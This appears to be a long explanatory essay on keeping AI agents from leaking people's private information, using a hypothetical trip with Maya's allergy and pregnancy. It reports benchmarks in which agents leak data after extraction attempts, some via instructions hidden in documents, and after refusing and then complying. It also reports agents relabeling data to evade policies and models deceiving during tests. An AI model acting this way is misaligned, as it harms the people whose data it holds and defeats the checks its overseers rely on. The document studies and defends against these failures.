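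A group's membership can change as well as its habits. *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of a model and an agent program, the software that gives the model its memory, files and tools. In 96 of its 208 scenarios, the group changes just before the test: people join or leave, roles change, groups merge or split, or a sharing arrangement starts or ends. The agent receives a reliable notice of the change, and then someone tries to extract protected information, perhaps by claiming permission or by hiding instructions in a document. The test counts a violation only if the agent produces something that reveals the information to people who should not have it, so reading a file doesn't count.

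Across all 208 scenarios, the violation rate ranged from 29% to 96%, although nearly every combination completed most of its legitimate tasks. The rate averaged 72% after two groups merged and 47% after a member was removed. Chen, Dong and colleagues classified 795 failures that followed a change. In 30% of them, the agent continued work it had begun under the old arrangement. In about a quarter, it treated a wider group as having access to everything, and in another quarter it trusted restricted material because the source was familiar. The remaining 19% involved permissions that had ended.

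The first kind of failure could expose Maya. Suppose Tom's planning agent keeps its notes in a folder that only Tom can open. A second team then joins the trip and gains access to the folder. If the agent goes on adding notes as before, everyone on both teams can read about her pregnancy.

Chen, Dong and colleagues also tested two agent programs running the same model, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, with a written reminder to respect group boundaries. The violation rate fell from 82.7% to 58.7% in OpenClaw but stayed at 96.2% in Hermes, which shows that the effect of an instruction depends partly on the software around the model. Some of OpenClaw's refusals repeated protected details, and Hermes sometimes refused at first but complied after repeated requests. Every scenario includes an attempt to extract information, so these rates don't measure how often agents would leak among well-meaning colleagues.

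### Better instructions

Perhaps the instructions in these tests were too vague, and agents need to know what they may say instead. Wang and Jiang (2026) tested this idea with eight models in a benchmark of more than 300 scenarios. In one, a woman is having chemotherapy and her agents have to arrange a hike with her friends. The most detailed instructions included approved, less specific phrases, such as "health considerations that limit activity intensity".

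Full disclosures dropped sharply, but partial ones increased because agents that would otherwise have left a subject alone now had an approved way to mention it. This raised total leakage when an agent dealt with another person or with another user's agent. Wang and Jiang call this the "abstraction paradox". If a colleague is already wondering why Maya is skipping the wine tasting, "she has some health considerations" is worse than saying nothing. The overall changes were small, with average leakage falling from 36% to 32% in two-party settings and rising from 11% to 13% in larger groups.

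Agents seem to keep to sharing limits better when they are given explicit lists. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a list of facts to share and a list of facts to withhold, along with public and private channels. Across 160 workplace scenarios and six models, the rate of serious privacy violations ranged from 1.5% for DeepSeek-R1 to 24.3% for Llama 4 Maverick. Most of these rates are well below those in the other benchmarks. The measures differ, but a likely reason is that someone had already decided which facts were secret. Violations also fell substantially when Gupta and colleagues marked the private facts and supplied cleaned-up versions of the useful ones. They point out that this assumes someone has already made the judgement the model was supposed to make.

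### Can a model check itself?

If an agent misjudges what to share while carrying out a task, it might help to make that judgement a separate step. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, which has the model list every flow of information in a planned action, using the five parameters of contextual integrity. The model then marks each flow as allowed or withheld and gives a reason. It can also apply extra rules, such as keeping phone numbers private, before it writes the message. This all happens in a single prompt, so the model checking the flows is the same one that might make the mistake.

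Microsoft tested PrivacyChecker on PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent has to act on material that contains private facts, for example by answering an email. *Privacy in Action* (2025), the paper behind the tool, reports that leaks fell from 33.1% to 8.3% with GPT-4o and from 36.1% to 7.3% with DeepSeek-R1. The researchers then built a live version, in which agents use working tools such as Gmail. For OpenAI's o3, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, they compared PrivacyChecker with a general instruction to be discreet:

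| Test with o3 | Leak rate with general instruction | Leak rate with PrivacyChecker |
|---|---|---|
| Two tools, original benchmark | 17.4% | 7.3% |
| Two tools, live | 24.3% | 6.7% |
| Three tools, original benchmark | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Three tools, live | 28.6% | 16.7% |

The check helped in every test, but in the live version it removed 72% of the leaks with two tools and only 42% with three. Microsoft concludes that the method scales to realistic work with many tools, which is hard to reconcile with a leak rate that more than doubled from two tools to three. Even an assistant that only reads mail, updates a calendar and writes to a hotel uses three tools.

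*Privacy in Action* traces some of the remaining leaks to faulty reasoning. In others, the model acted against its own judgement, for example by including a fact it had decided to withhold. More careful reasoning won't prevent the second kind of leak if nothing forces the message to follow the decision.

Gupta and colleagues later tested PrivacyChecker on their own scenarios. It reduced violations from 24.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol alone to about 6%. But the system then gathered only 77.9% of the facts it needed, down from 97.0%. In Maya's case, it could miss the nut allergy. Microsoft had reported that the tool preserved an agent's ability to finish its task, but it did not do so on these scenarios.

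Other forms of self-checking have given mixed results. YS and colleagues had agents go through a list of questions before each message, including whether the message would reveal a forbidden fact. Violations fell from 8.1% to 3.8% with GPT-5 but rose from 1.5% to 5.1% with DeepSeek-R1. Liu gave one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, a checklist of its duties. The share of negotiations in which it exceeded its authority fell from 12% to 8%, but its overall success rate stayed at 30%. A guard written in ordinary code, which checked binding steps before they took effect, cut that share to 2%. But the guard didn't read the agent's messages, and the model still revealed confidential facts in more than half of its negotiations.

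### The limits of the tests

Researchers invented nearly all the people and secrets in these benchmarks. This protects real people, but it leaves nobody to ask whether a disclosure would have bothered them. The scenarios also contain many more secrets and traps than an ordinary day at work. Some models in *Trilemma* wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, but Taraz and colleagues found that this did not stop them from deceiving.

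The researchers also chose the norms. When human reviewers checked the *PiSAs* labels for who may see a fact, they agreed in 80.6% of cases, so about one in five is open to dispute. Some of the distinctions are so fine that many people would struggle to explain them. In Wang and Jiang's hiking scenario, "health considerations that limit activity intensity" is acceptable, but saying that the woman has medical reasons for needing lighter activity counts as a partial leak.

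In most of the studies, another language model decides whether a leak occurred. When Chen, Dong and colleagues compared their methods with a human audit, fixed rules found only a third of the violations, while a model found 94.5%. But models miss some leaks and report others that didn't happen. Priyanshu and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound, while El Yagoubi and colleagues regard theirs as a lower one. Liu avoids the problem by searching for exact strings, but this misses secrets that an agent paraphrases.

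Several of the results also come from models that are now old or small. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced much of the *AgentLeak* data, and the tests with two and three tools used o3. *PiSAs* shows that much newer models still break limits, but it can't show whether they would repeat the specific failures seen in the earlier studies.

Few of the tests cover a situation like Maya's. In *Trilemma*, *Got a Secret?* and *Faithful Delegates?*, the secret belongs to the agent's own user, who can at least correct the agent or stop using it. *PiSAs* includes facts about other people, and half of the fixed-group scenarios in *CoSec* protect someone other than the agent's user. But these benchmarks mostly start with the limits already set, so they don't measure what is lost if Tom passes on only some of Maya's conditions.

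## How can conditions be written down and attached to data?

Instructions in a prompt affect only the model that receives it. Maya's conditions also have to bind the hotel, which runs software that Tom did not choose and cannot inspect. Someone therefore has to write the conditions in a form that other programs can read, attach them to her two facts, and give each recipient a reason to comply. Computer scientists have worked on these problems since the early 2000s under the name "usage control", which means rules on who may receive data and what they may do with it afterward.

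### From asking permission to setting terms

Under originator control, one of the simplest such rules, anyone who receives a document needs approval from whoever issued it before passing it on. American intelligence agencies handle some of their data this way. *ORCON Need to Know Access*, a specification from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes how software should match the markings on the data with the attributes of the person asking for it.

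Under originator control, the hotel's agent would have to ask Maya before putting her allergy in the group's booking confirmation, which would prevent that disclosure. But she would also be asked every time anyone wanted to pass the information on, even to the hotel's own kitchen. The rule also protects the originator, who may not be the subject. If Priya had let the pregnancy slip, Tom's assistant would have to ask Priya.

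A recipient needs fewer approvals if the terms are set in advance. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) proposes a general model for this. Traditional access control checks once, before access begins. This model can also check while the recipient is using the data, and end access partway through. Each decision can depend on authorisations, which concern the attributes of the requester and the data; obligations, which someone must fulfil to get or keep access; and conditions, which concern the surroundings, such as the time. For the hotel, these might be that it is the one Tom booked, that it has promised to delete the allergy information, and that the trip hasn't ended. Using the data can also change an attribute, as when opening an e-book reduces the reader's balance. Maya could use this to let the hotel open her record only twice.

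Park and Sandhu call the party seeking access the "subject" and the person the data describes the "identifiee". They write that the provider, recipient and identifiee would ideally all take part in the decision. But they leave delegation and control by several parties to later work, so their model doesn't specify what happens if Maya and Tom disagree.

### Promises that the sender can't enforce

Once the hotel has a copy of the allergy information, any further checks have to run on the hotel's computers. *Distributed Usage Control* (Pretschner, Hilty and Basin, 2006) classifies obligations by how much influence the sender still has. An obligation is controllable if a mechanism makes the recipient's system comply, such as a media player that enforces a copying limit. It is observable if the sender can detect a breach. If it is neither, the sender can only trust the recipient to meet it.

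The sender can back up an observable obligation with a compensation, such as a lower trust rating or legal action, that applies if the recipient breaches the obligation. Pretschner and colleagues compare this to traffic cameras. The police can't stop drivers from going through red lights, but they can fine the ones the cameras catch.

To turn an ideal policy into an enforceable one, the sender first picks out the controllable obligations and then the observable ones. Where possible, the sender weakens the others until a breach would be visible, then attaches a compensation to every observable obligation. Any breach of the weaker version must also breach the original, so that nobody is penalized for complying. For example, it is difficult to check whether the hotel has deleted the allergy record, but its system could report that it ran the delete command. The hotel has broken its promise if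 the command never ran, though another copy may still exist even if it did.

Maya's conditions on the hotel come out as follows:

| Condition | What Tom's assistant can do | How far it can enforce the condition |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel does not learn of the pregnancy | Leave it out of the message | Fully, as long as the food list doesn't give it away |
| The hotel deletes the allergy after the trip | Ask for a report that the delete command ran, and complain if none comes | Observable in a weaker form |
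| The hotel does not tell colleagues | Check the group confirmation when Tom receives his copy | Observable only after the disclosure, and only in that message |
| The hotel uses the allergy only for meals | Ask for a promise | Trusted |

Each holder also has to impose the terms on the next one. In an example from Pretschner and colleagues, a phone subscriber wants a location service to delete her position after using it. The phone network passes the position to the service, so the network has to make deletion a condition of the transfer. Some limits need wider cooperation. Kelbert and Pretschner, in *Decentralized Distributed Data Usage Control*, give the example of a document that no more than three employees may ever read. If copies exist on several computers, no single computer can enforce that limit, and reporting every use to a central monitor takes a lot of communication.

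### Sticking the policy to the data

*Privacy-enabled Services for Enterprises* (Karjoth, Schunter and Waidner, 2002) describes an early sticky policy at IBM. When a customer fills in a form, the company stores its privacy policy and her choices with her answers, and these stay attached even if the data goes to another company. The IBM system inferred the purpose of a request from the program that made it, so a request from a program that prints mass mailings would count as marketing. That works if each program has one purpose, but Tom's assistant might use the same program to book meals and to write the team newsletter.

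The IBM design had no strong way to keep the policy and the data together. Pearson and Casassa Mont, in *Sticky Policies*, working at Hewlett-Packard, added encryption and a trust authority, an independent party that checks recipients before giving them the key. Suppose Maya uses their method to send the hotel her allergy, and Tom's assistant only delivers the package:

1. Maya's software writes the policy, generates a random key K, and encrypts the allergy with K.
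2. It computes a hash of the policy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. It joins K to the hash and encrypts the pair so that only the trust authority can open it. Then it signs the result with Maya's private key. The hotel receives the policy, this signed envelope and the encrypted allergy.
3. The hotel sends the policy and the envelope to the trust authority, but keeps the encrypted allergy.
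4. The authority checks that the package is genuine and that the hotel meets the policy. It may ask for a signed promise, consult a blacklist, or inspect the hotel's software remotely. It logs any promises the hotel makes.
5. If the checks succeed, the authority encrypts K and the hash so that only the hotel can open them. The hotel recovers K, checks the policy against the hash, and decrypts the allergy.

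In symbols, the package in step 2 is

Policy, E, Sig(Priv_Maya, E), Enc(K, allergy), where E = Enc(Pub_TA, K‖h(Policy)).

Here h is the hash function, ‖ joins two items, and Pub_TA is the trust authority's public key. The hash prevents the hotel from replacing "delete after the trip" with "keep for marketing", because the new text would not match the envelope. Maya can also encrypt the information about the pregnancy with a different key, so that decrypting one fact does not reveal the other. If the hotel passes the allergy information to a caterer, the process repeats, and the hotel may add its own conditions to Maya's.

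The hotel's software has to interpret the policy, so Maya would choose from a list of terms that the hotel publishes. "What its kitchen needs" would have to become one of those terms.

Encryption protects the allergy information only until step 5, when the hotel has ordinary text that it can copy, print or keep after the trip. Pearson and Casassa Mont acknowledge that decryption breaks the binding and that a recipient can go back on its promises. The authority's log would help Maya prove that the hotel made a promise, but it can't retrieve the copies. *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (Nazir, Rehmani and colleagues, 2026) cites an American case in which someone used a medical practice's legitimate credentials to open a patient's record. The patient later heard from a person who had photographs of her printed records.

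Nazir and colleagues address a different weakness. A single trust authority can fail or fall under an attacker's control, so their system, SPEAR-Q, has several independent nodes evaluate the sticky policy and releases the data only if a strict majority agrees. With five nodes, an attacker who controlled two could not force a release. When too few nodes were reachable, the system refused access. All 9,000 requests in the performance test finished without an error or timeout, although responses slowed as the load grew. SPEAR-Q also checks later requests made through participating systems, but it can't control how someone uses a photograph of the data.

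An agent's language model generally needs readable text in its prompt, so encrypted data must be decrypted, and loses its cryptographic protection, before the model starts work. Unless other software carries labels through the computation, compliance with the data's conditions then depends on the model following instructions.

Chadwick and Fatema (2012), in *A Privacy Preserving Authorisation System for the Cloud*, assume instead that the service holding the data is trustworthy, and leave out the encryption. Their system stores the policy with the data and sends both to the next service, which must refuse the data if it can't evaluate the policy. The same rule would suit agents. If the hotel's agent did not recognise Maya's permission record, it would have to decline the allergy information, and Tom could phone the hotel instead. Chadwick and Fatema also keep separate policies for the law,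 the data subject, the issuer and the organisation controlling the data. Another component resolves conflicts between these policies, so Priya's permission could not silently overwrite Maya's.

### Maya's record in ODRL

Sender and recipient also need a common language for these policies. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, expresses them as permissions, prohibitions and duties. A rule names an action, the data it applies to and the party it binds, and it can have constraints such as a purpose or a date. Maya's agreement with Tom could contain four rules, all binding Tom and the agents he uses for the trip:

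| Rule | Action | Data | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Use | Both facts | For safe meals on this trip, until it ends |
| Permission | Distribute | Nut allergy; foods to avoid, without the reason | To the hotel, for the same purpose and period, with a duty to pass on the hotel's terms |
| Prohibition | Distribute | Both facts | To colleagues |
| Duty | Delete | Both facts | When the trip ends |

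A second policy would let the hotel use the allergy and the food list for meals, forbid it to share them with Maya's colleagues, and require it to delete both afterwards. ODRL's *nextPolicy* term sets the policy that a later recipient must follow.

But writing "delete" in an ODRL policy doesn't ensure that anything gets deleted, because, as Lee and Lee (2026) point out in *Subjects, Not Authors*, the standard doesn't assign any program to carry out duties. The parties also need to agree on what "safe meals on this trip" covers. They can define such terms in a profile, which is an agreed addition to ODRL's vocabulary. A draft profile for sharing data between organisations has roles for a provider, consumer, controller and broker, but none for the person the data describes. A policy Priya issued about Maya's pregnancy could therefore be well formed without giving Maya a role.

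ODRL allows an agent to be a party to a rule but, according to Lee and Lee, has no way to limit how far that agent can delegate its work. *nextPolicy*, *distribute* and the related term *grantUse* all depend on the data moving to someone else. But if Tom's planning agent starts a second agent to compare menus, that agent might work on the data where it already is. Maya has no standard way to say "one further agent at most, and only the list of foods". Lee and Lee propose limits on the actions, fields, purpose and number of handovers, but they have not tested them.

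### Where the record would go in MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol call and the Agent2Agent message described earlier have no field for purpose or onward sharing. An Agent2Agent extension could still carry Maya's ODRL policy, and the developer of a Model Context Protocol tool could add purpose as an argument.

The International Data Spaces Association, an industry body for data sharing, has a more ambitious aim. It envisages a Model Context Protocol client that "guarantees that policies of the data sharing contract will be respected" (rulebook quoted in Lee and Lee). Software around the protocol would have to provide that guarantee.

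### Enforcing a duty in the tool call

Lee and Lee built and tested a program of this kind. They work for Korea Trade Network, where exporters, carriers and customs authorities exchange documents. Their setting is a dataspace, in which organisations negotiate agreements and software called a connector decides whether each document may be sent but doesn't alter its contents. The test document was a certificate of origin, which combines public facts and quantities with the identities of the companies involved. The agreement included a duty to remove the identities before an agent saw them.

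In the simplest arrangement, the duty appears only in the agent's prompt. In Lee and Lee's alternative, software compiles the duty into an instruction for a gateway between the agent and its tools, and the gateway removes the protected fields from the tool's reply before the model receives it. Protected fields reached the text bound for the model in 105 of 105 cases with the prompt alone and in 0 of 105 with the compiled duty. The gateway removed nothing it should have kept.

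This test called no models, and nothing in the prompt-only arrangement could have removed a field, so its result of 105 out of 105 was inevitable. The test is useful because it shows that the compiler identified the right fields, including nested and repeated ones, and that the gateway removed them cleanly.

Lee and Lee then tested nine model configurations behind the gateway. When the duty was only in the prompt, models revealed protected values in 56 of 219 answers to requests designed to extract them, and in 5 of 220 answers to ordinary requests. With the compiled duty, they revealed none. Three configurations leaked nothing even without the compiled duty, but they had still received the values. In a separate test, 27 of the 52 leaks occurred when a model refused a request but quoted the protected value in its refusal.

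The method failed when protected information was outside the named fields. Lee and Lee prepared 16 harder cases, such as ones in which a value appeared in free text or a scanned attachment, or in which a reader could work it out from permitted fields. Their scoring method could detect exposure in seven of these cases, and the value was exposed in all seven. Maya's information is closer to these cases, because Tom typed it as a sentence and the food list hints at the pregnancy. A gateway could protect her two facts only after someone had separated them into fields.

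The standard vocabulary had no term for removing a class of fields, so an existing connector rejected the duty. Lee and Lee added a term with 18 lines in four existing files and two short new files. The duty then went through a real negotiation and produced the same results at the gateway. Anyone else who wants to use the duty would have to adopt the same term.

Checking permission at every step also takes time. In Lee and Lee's prototype, it added about 20 milliseconds to each tool call, or roughly a second to a plan with 50 steps. Reusing each decision for five seconds removed nearly all the delay, but the system then granted permission 99 more times under an agreement the provider had already revoked.

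### Why an agent should not write the policy that binds it

Tom's assistant has read Maya's message, so it could easily turn her words into a permission record. But the record limits what the assistant may do. If the assistant's version takes effect without review, the gateway will enforce even a mistaken summary such as "OK to share". An attacker could also hide instructions in something the assistant reads, such as an email from the hotel. Lee and Lee call the danger of an agent writing its own rules the "authorship hazard".

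Lee and Lee's design lets an agent draft a policy, but only a person can approve it for use. The approval is tied to a hash of the exact draft, works once and soon expires, so an agent can't get one version approved and publish another. The agent's draft can still influence the person approving it. Lee and Lee aim to limit that influence but don't claim to remove it.

An agent can also weaken a policy without changing its text, by relabeling the data it covers. If Maya's policy forbids sending health information to colleagues and the assistant relabels her food list from "health" to "catering", the prohibition no longer covers the list. Lee and Lee tested this in a simulation with 90 edits to their trade agreement, checking each against 344,512 possible requests. Six of the edits changed only a field's sensitivity label. Each of the six allowed requests that the policy had blocked, and the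 gateway had to remove only two fields instead of three. A checker that compared only the policy's text missed all six. Lee and Lee therefore require a person to review changes to labels too.

They did not measure how often reviewers would spot a harmful change, but they estimate that a central team would need one reviewer for every 20 to 138 participating organisations, depending on how many drafts came in. In Maya's case, the natural reviewer is Tom, who may click "approve" without reading much, and the conditions aren't his. Maya could better judge whether the record matches what she meant, but she would need some way to see it.

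### Catching violations afterwards

A gateway can stop a field from reaching a model, but it can't control what the hotel's staff do with a printed list. Liao, Thipireddy and Weitzner (2025), in *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment*, argue that strict prevention is also hard to adopt, because many tools require developers to annotate data by hand or organisations to install special hardware. They designed their protocol, OTrace, to make misuse visible and punishable.

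In Liao and colleagues' example, Alice lets a budgeting app collect her transactions from her bank. Both companies file attestations, which are statements of what they did with her data, with a traceability agent that acts for her. These cover consent, sharing, access, processing and requests such as deletion. The bank and the app both report each transfer, much as in double-entry bookkeeping, so if the app leaves one out, its records won't match the bank's. But only the app reports on its internal processing, so nobody can check those attestations against a second set. Liao and colleagues argue that if the app promised complete records and then left something out, regulators could treat that as deceptive under existing American consumer law.

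OTrace would work less well for Maya than for Alice. The matching works best when one side is trustworthy, as a regulated bank may be, and Tom's assistant has no comparable standing. If neither side is trustworthy, the protocol depends on legal enforcement for nearly everything the consumer can't check herself. Maya would also need a traceability agent and an introduction to the hotel, even though she isn't making the booking.

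Someone also has to check the records against the conditions. As Datta and colleagues recognise, a log never contains everything a policy mentions. Their algorithm, called *reduce*, checks what it can and returns the rest:

reduce(L, φ) = ψ

Here L is the log, φ is the policy, and ψ is the part of the policy that can't yet be settled from the log. Suppose Tom runs the algorithm a week before departure, after his assistant has told the hotel about the allergy. The log shows that Maya agreed, that the recipient was the hotel, and that the trip hadn't ended. The algorithm leaves open whether the purpose was safe meals and whether the hotel will delete its record of the allergy. After the trip, the log gains a report from the hotel's system that it has deleted the record. If Tom accepts the report as evidence of deletion, a second run leaves only the question of purpose, which he has to judge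 himself. New entries never reverse a settled point, so he doesn't have to start again each time.

Datta and colleagues used *reduce* to check simulated logs against the whole HIPAA Privacy Rule. An assistant can also run it before acting, by adding the planned message to a copy of the log. If the result is "violation", the assistant can stop. If some conditions remain open, it can show them to Tom before sending anything. But *reduce* can only check messages that someone recorded. Attestations from both sides would help, since a transfer missing from one record might appear in the other.

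The more harm a violation would do, the less the assistant should rely on later checks. If the hotel keeps Maya's allergy on file for an extra month, the record can still be deleted after an audit, before anyone misuses it. If her colleagues learn that she is pregnant, no audit can undo that. The assistant can reasonably tell the hotel about the allergy in return for a promise and a deletion report, but it should keep the pregnancy out of the message.

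## What conditions apply when information from several people is combined?

Agents often mix one person's information with another's. Suppose Ravi is bringing his own team on the trip and has told Tom what the team can spend. He is happy for the finance department to know, but not the hotel, which might raise its prices to match. Tom's planning agent writes a summary that includes both Maya's nut allergy and Ravi's budget. Maya agreed that the hotel could know about the allergy, and Ravi agreed that finance could know the budget, but neither said who could read a summary containing both.

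Information flow control can work out the conditions on combined information from the conditions on each fact. It attaches a label to each piece of data to show who may read it, carries the labels through each computation, and blocks any output that the labels forbid.

### Ordering labels by strictness

The basic rule for combining labels comes from Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). She ordered labels by strictness and wrote A → B when information labelled A may flow into a place labelled B. In her example of a system with medical, financial and criminal records, medical information may flow into a file labelled "medical" or "medical and financial", but not into one labelled only "financial".

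A report that draws on medical and financial records therefore needs the label "medical and financial". Adding "criminal" would also protect it, but would shut out readers for no reason. In general, the result takes the least strict label that is at least as strict as every input's. This label is the join of the inputs' labels, written A ⊔ B, and it has two properties:

- A → A ⊔ B and B → A ⊔ B.
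- If A → C and B → C, then A ⊔ B → C.

The join of two labels is the least strict label that both can flow to, so it keeps every input's restrictions and adds no unnecessary ones. A lattice is an ordered set of labels in which every pair has a join and a strictest label that can flow to both.

The second property also means that anyone who may receive two facts separately may receive them together. Denning points out that a database can control access to names, salaries and name–salary pairs separately, so that a reader cleared only for names can't get the pairs. But a reader cleared for both names and salaries can match them up. The join therefore can't prevent cumulative disclosure.

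### Owners and readers

In a military system, a central authority can classify a file and later downgrade it. Maya and Ravi have no authority they both trust with their information. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) introduced labels for people in this position, and *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (Myers and Liskov, 2000) gives a fuller account.

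In their model, a label is a set of policies. Each policy names an owner, whose privacy it protects, and the readers that the owner accepts. The labels on the two facts are:

L_Maya = {Maya: Tom, planner, hotel}

L_Ravi = {Ravi: Tom, planner, finance}

Here "planner" is the planning agent. To join two labels, the system simply keeps all their policies:

L_Maya ⊔ L_Ravi = {Maya: Tom, planner, hotel; Ravi: Tom, planner, finance}

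Every owner's policy must be obeyed, so only someone on both lists may read the summary:

{Tom, planner, hotel} ∩ {Tom, planner, finance} = {Tom, planner}

Myers and Liskov call this intersection the effective reader set. Ravi's policy excludes the hotel and Maya's excludes finance, so neither the hotel nor finance can receive the summary, even though each could receive one of the facts in it.

Maya and Ravi can't read the summary either. In the later paper, owners count as readers only if their policies list them, so under the label above the assistant could not even send Maya her own allergy to check. The paper also mentions a version in which owners can always read under their own policies, and *Decentralized Delimited Release*, by Magazinius, Askarov and Sabelfeld, adopts it. Maya could then see her own allergy, but still not the summary, because Ravi's policy doesn't list her.

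Anyone may make a label stricter by removing a reader or adding a policy. Loosening a label is called declassification, and owners may loosen only their own policies. The system therefore has to store each owner's list separately. If it kept only the merged list, which contains Tom and the planner, and Ravi later agreed to include the hotel, it would have no record that Maya had already accepted the hotel.

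### Two ways to reach the hotel

The simplest solution is for the planner to write the hotel a separate message using only Maya's data, so that only her policy, which lists the hotel, applies. The planner has to work from the original allergy information, because if it deletes Ravi's line from the finished summary, a strict system will still apply both policies to what remains.

Ravi's budget must not influence the message in other ways. Suppose the planner asks for a nut-free tasting menu if the budget is above €60 a head, and a nut-free buffet otherwise. Neither request mentions money, but a hotel that knows the rule can tell whether the budget is above €60. Denning calls this an implicit flow. It can occur even when a program skips a step, because a reader may learn something from the omission. Myers and Liskov therefore analyse programs before they run, so that the check covers branches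 the program doesn't take. A language model's choices are not written out as branches that can be checked in this way.

The alternative is to ask Ravi to add the hotel to his policy. If he does, the effective readers become Tom, the planner and the hotel, and the planner can send the hotel the whole summary. To send it to finance, the planner would need Maya's agreement instead. Tom can't agree for either of them, because he can read both facts but owns neither.

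Myers and Liskov's formal rule lets a program change a label from L₁ to L₂ if

L₁ ⊑ L₂ ⊔ L_A

The symbol ⊑ means "is no stricter than". L_A contains one policy for each person the program acts for, with that person as owner and no readers. If the program acts for Ravi, L_A is {Ravi: }, which is at least as strict as any policy Ravi could have written. The condition therefore holds for his old policy whatever L₂ contains, so he can loosen it freely. L_A contains no policy for Maya, so L₂ must still contain a policy at least as strict as hers. If the program acts only for Tom, neither Ravi's policy nor Maya's can be loosened.

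Ravi might prefer to release something less revealing than his budget. Magazinius and colleagues let owners specify exactly what a program may release. Suppose Ravi and Lena, who leads a third team, agree that the hotel may learn their combined budget but not either team's share. The total is €200 whether the two budgets are €100 and €100 or €50 and €150, so an acceptable program must send the hotel the same message in both cases.

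A program that adds the two figures passes this test, because it sends €200 each time. A program that first replaces Ravi's figure with Lena's and then adds them fails, because it sends twice Lena's budget instead of the real total, which is €200 in one case and €300 in the other. Magazinius and colleagues built a monitor that blocks such programs, though it also blocks some harmless ones. When owners disagree, the monitor allows only what all of them accept. If Lena would let the hotel see each figure but Ravi would release only the total, the hotel gets only the total.

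### How the readers run out

Each new fact can remove readers, and none can add any. Suppose Tom's assistant keeps running notes on the trip:

| Fact added to the notes | Readers its owner accepts | Who may now read the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's allergy | Tom, planner, hotel | Tom, planner, hotel |
| Ravi's budget | Tom, planner, finance | Tom, planner |
| Lena's visa problem | Tom, human resources | Tom |
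| A confidential fare from the airline | Planner, finance | Nobody |

Each restriction is reasonable by itself, but once his assistant's notes combine four facts, even Tom can't read them. Myers and Liskov treat information as released only when it leaves the system, so the software may keep processing the notes, but it can't send the result to anyone.

Combining data from just two owners can produce a result that nobody can read. In an example from Myers and Liskov, Bob gives his tax data to a program that also uses its maker's secret database. Bob's policy allows only Bob to read his data, and the maker's policy allows only the maker to read the database. Both policies apply to the completed tax form, so nobody can read it until the program, acting for its maker, removes the maker's policy. In slides for *Disjunction Category Labels* (2011), Stefan, Russo and colleagues mark the stage before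 this removal "Overly restrictive!"

In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for agents whose labels include a set of permitted readers. As an agent takes in more information, this set can only stay the same or shrink, so reading more can never unblock a recipient. Their system can get past a block by obtaining approval for one specific message or by using a trusted program to transform the data, for example by removing personal details. It can also avoid a block by reading restrictive material in a separate branch, so that the main agent's label doesn't change.

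Deleting a fact doesn't necessarily restore access for the readers it excluded, either. Denning describes systems that never lowered a file's label, even after replacing its contents. In such a system, the hotel still couldn't read the notes after Ravi's budget was deleted from them.

Researchers call this build-up of restrictions label creep. Some of it is unnecessary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that systems currently have to assume a language model's output carries the labels of all its inputs, even those that had no effect on it. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call. On an agent running the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. More precise tracking would not help with the trip summary, because the summary does contain both facts.

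The arrangement of agents also matters. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents working through tasks of 20 tool calls, without running any language models. Once an agent had handled sensitive information, everything it did afterwards counted as sensitive. They measured the share of tool calls that counted as sensitive, and compared each arrangement with an ideal one in which agents that needed to exchange information could do so directly.

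With five working agents and four sensitive tool calls, sending messages through a central agent raised the affected share by about five percentage points over the ideal, and a ring of agents raised it by about three. Labels spread less in densely connected groups because fewer messages passed through agents that didn't need them. Dividing the work among more agents also helped, although the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Assigning the sensitive tools to particular agents helped too. For Tom, one agent would handle meals and another would handle budgets.

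But some labels spread even in the ideal arrangement, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that these systems also need declassification. Their simulation measures how far labels spread, which only roughly indicates how much useful work a real system would block.

Myers and Liskov's example of a medical study shows how much declassification a useful project can need. Researchers want to analyse patients' records with another company's statistics software, and they need four separate releases:

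1. A program that the patient trusts removes identifying details and replaces the patient's policy with one owned by the researchers.
2. The researchers allow the statistics software to read the data.
3. The software's owner removes its own policy from the results.
4. The researchers publish.

After step 1, the patient no longer owns a policy on the data, so she has no say in the later steps. Myers and Liskov consider publication acceptable if the study has so many patients that nobody could identify any of them from the results. Maya's information isn't combined with that of enough people to conceal her identity. If she wants the hotel to know about her allergy, she should add the hotel as a reader and keep ownership of the policy.

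### Adding purpose, expiry and obligations

A list of permitted readers covers only part of a permission record. Under Maya's label, the hotel could use the information about her allergy for marketing and keep it forever, because the label records only that the hotel may read it.

Hayati and Abadi (2004), in *Language-Based Enforcement of Privacy Policies*, added purpose by treating each purpose as if it were a person who could own a policy. For example, a program counts visits to a website for its administrators, and the count is labeled {WebAdmin: }. If a programmer tries to store the count under {Marketing: }, the checker rejects the program. A "trip meals" purpose could protect Maya's allergy in the same way. However, the checker relies on people naming purposes honestly, and Hayati and Abadi warn that a component called "Statistics" might do something else.

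They also added retention periods to the labels, so that data marked for no retention could not flow into data marked for indefinite retention. Expiry dates can work the same way, with earlier dates counting as stricter. This prevents a program from copying the allergy into a longer-lived file, but another program still has to delete the original on time.

Obligations could accumulate, so that whoever holds the result owes everything that its inputs required. Denning notes that a label can combine several scales, each with its own ordering. With all four parts included, the summary's record might look like this:

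| Part of the record | Maya's allergy | Ravi's budget | Rule for combining | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Tom, planner, hotel | Tom, planner, finance | Keep those on both lists | Tom, planner |
| Purpose | Meals on this trip | Anything to do with this trip | Keep what both allow | Meals on this trip |
| Expiry | End of the trip | End of the financial year | Take the earlier date | End of the trip |
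| Obligations | Delete after the trip | Keep for the year-end audit | Keep them all | Delete after the trip; keep for the audit |

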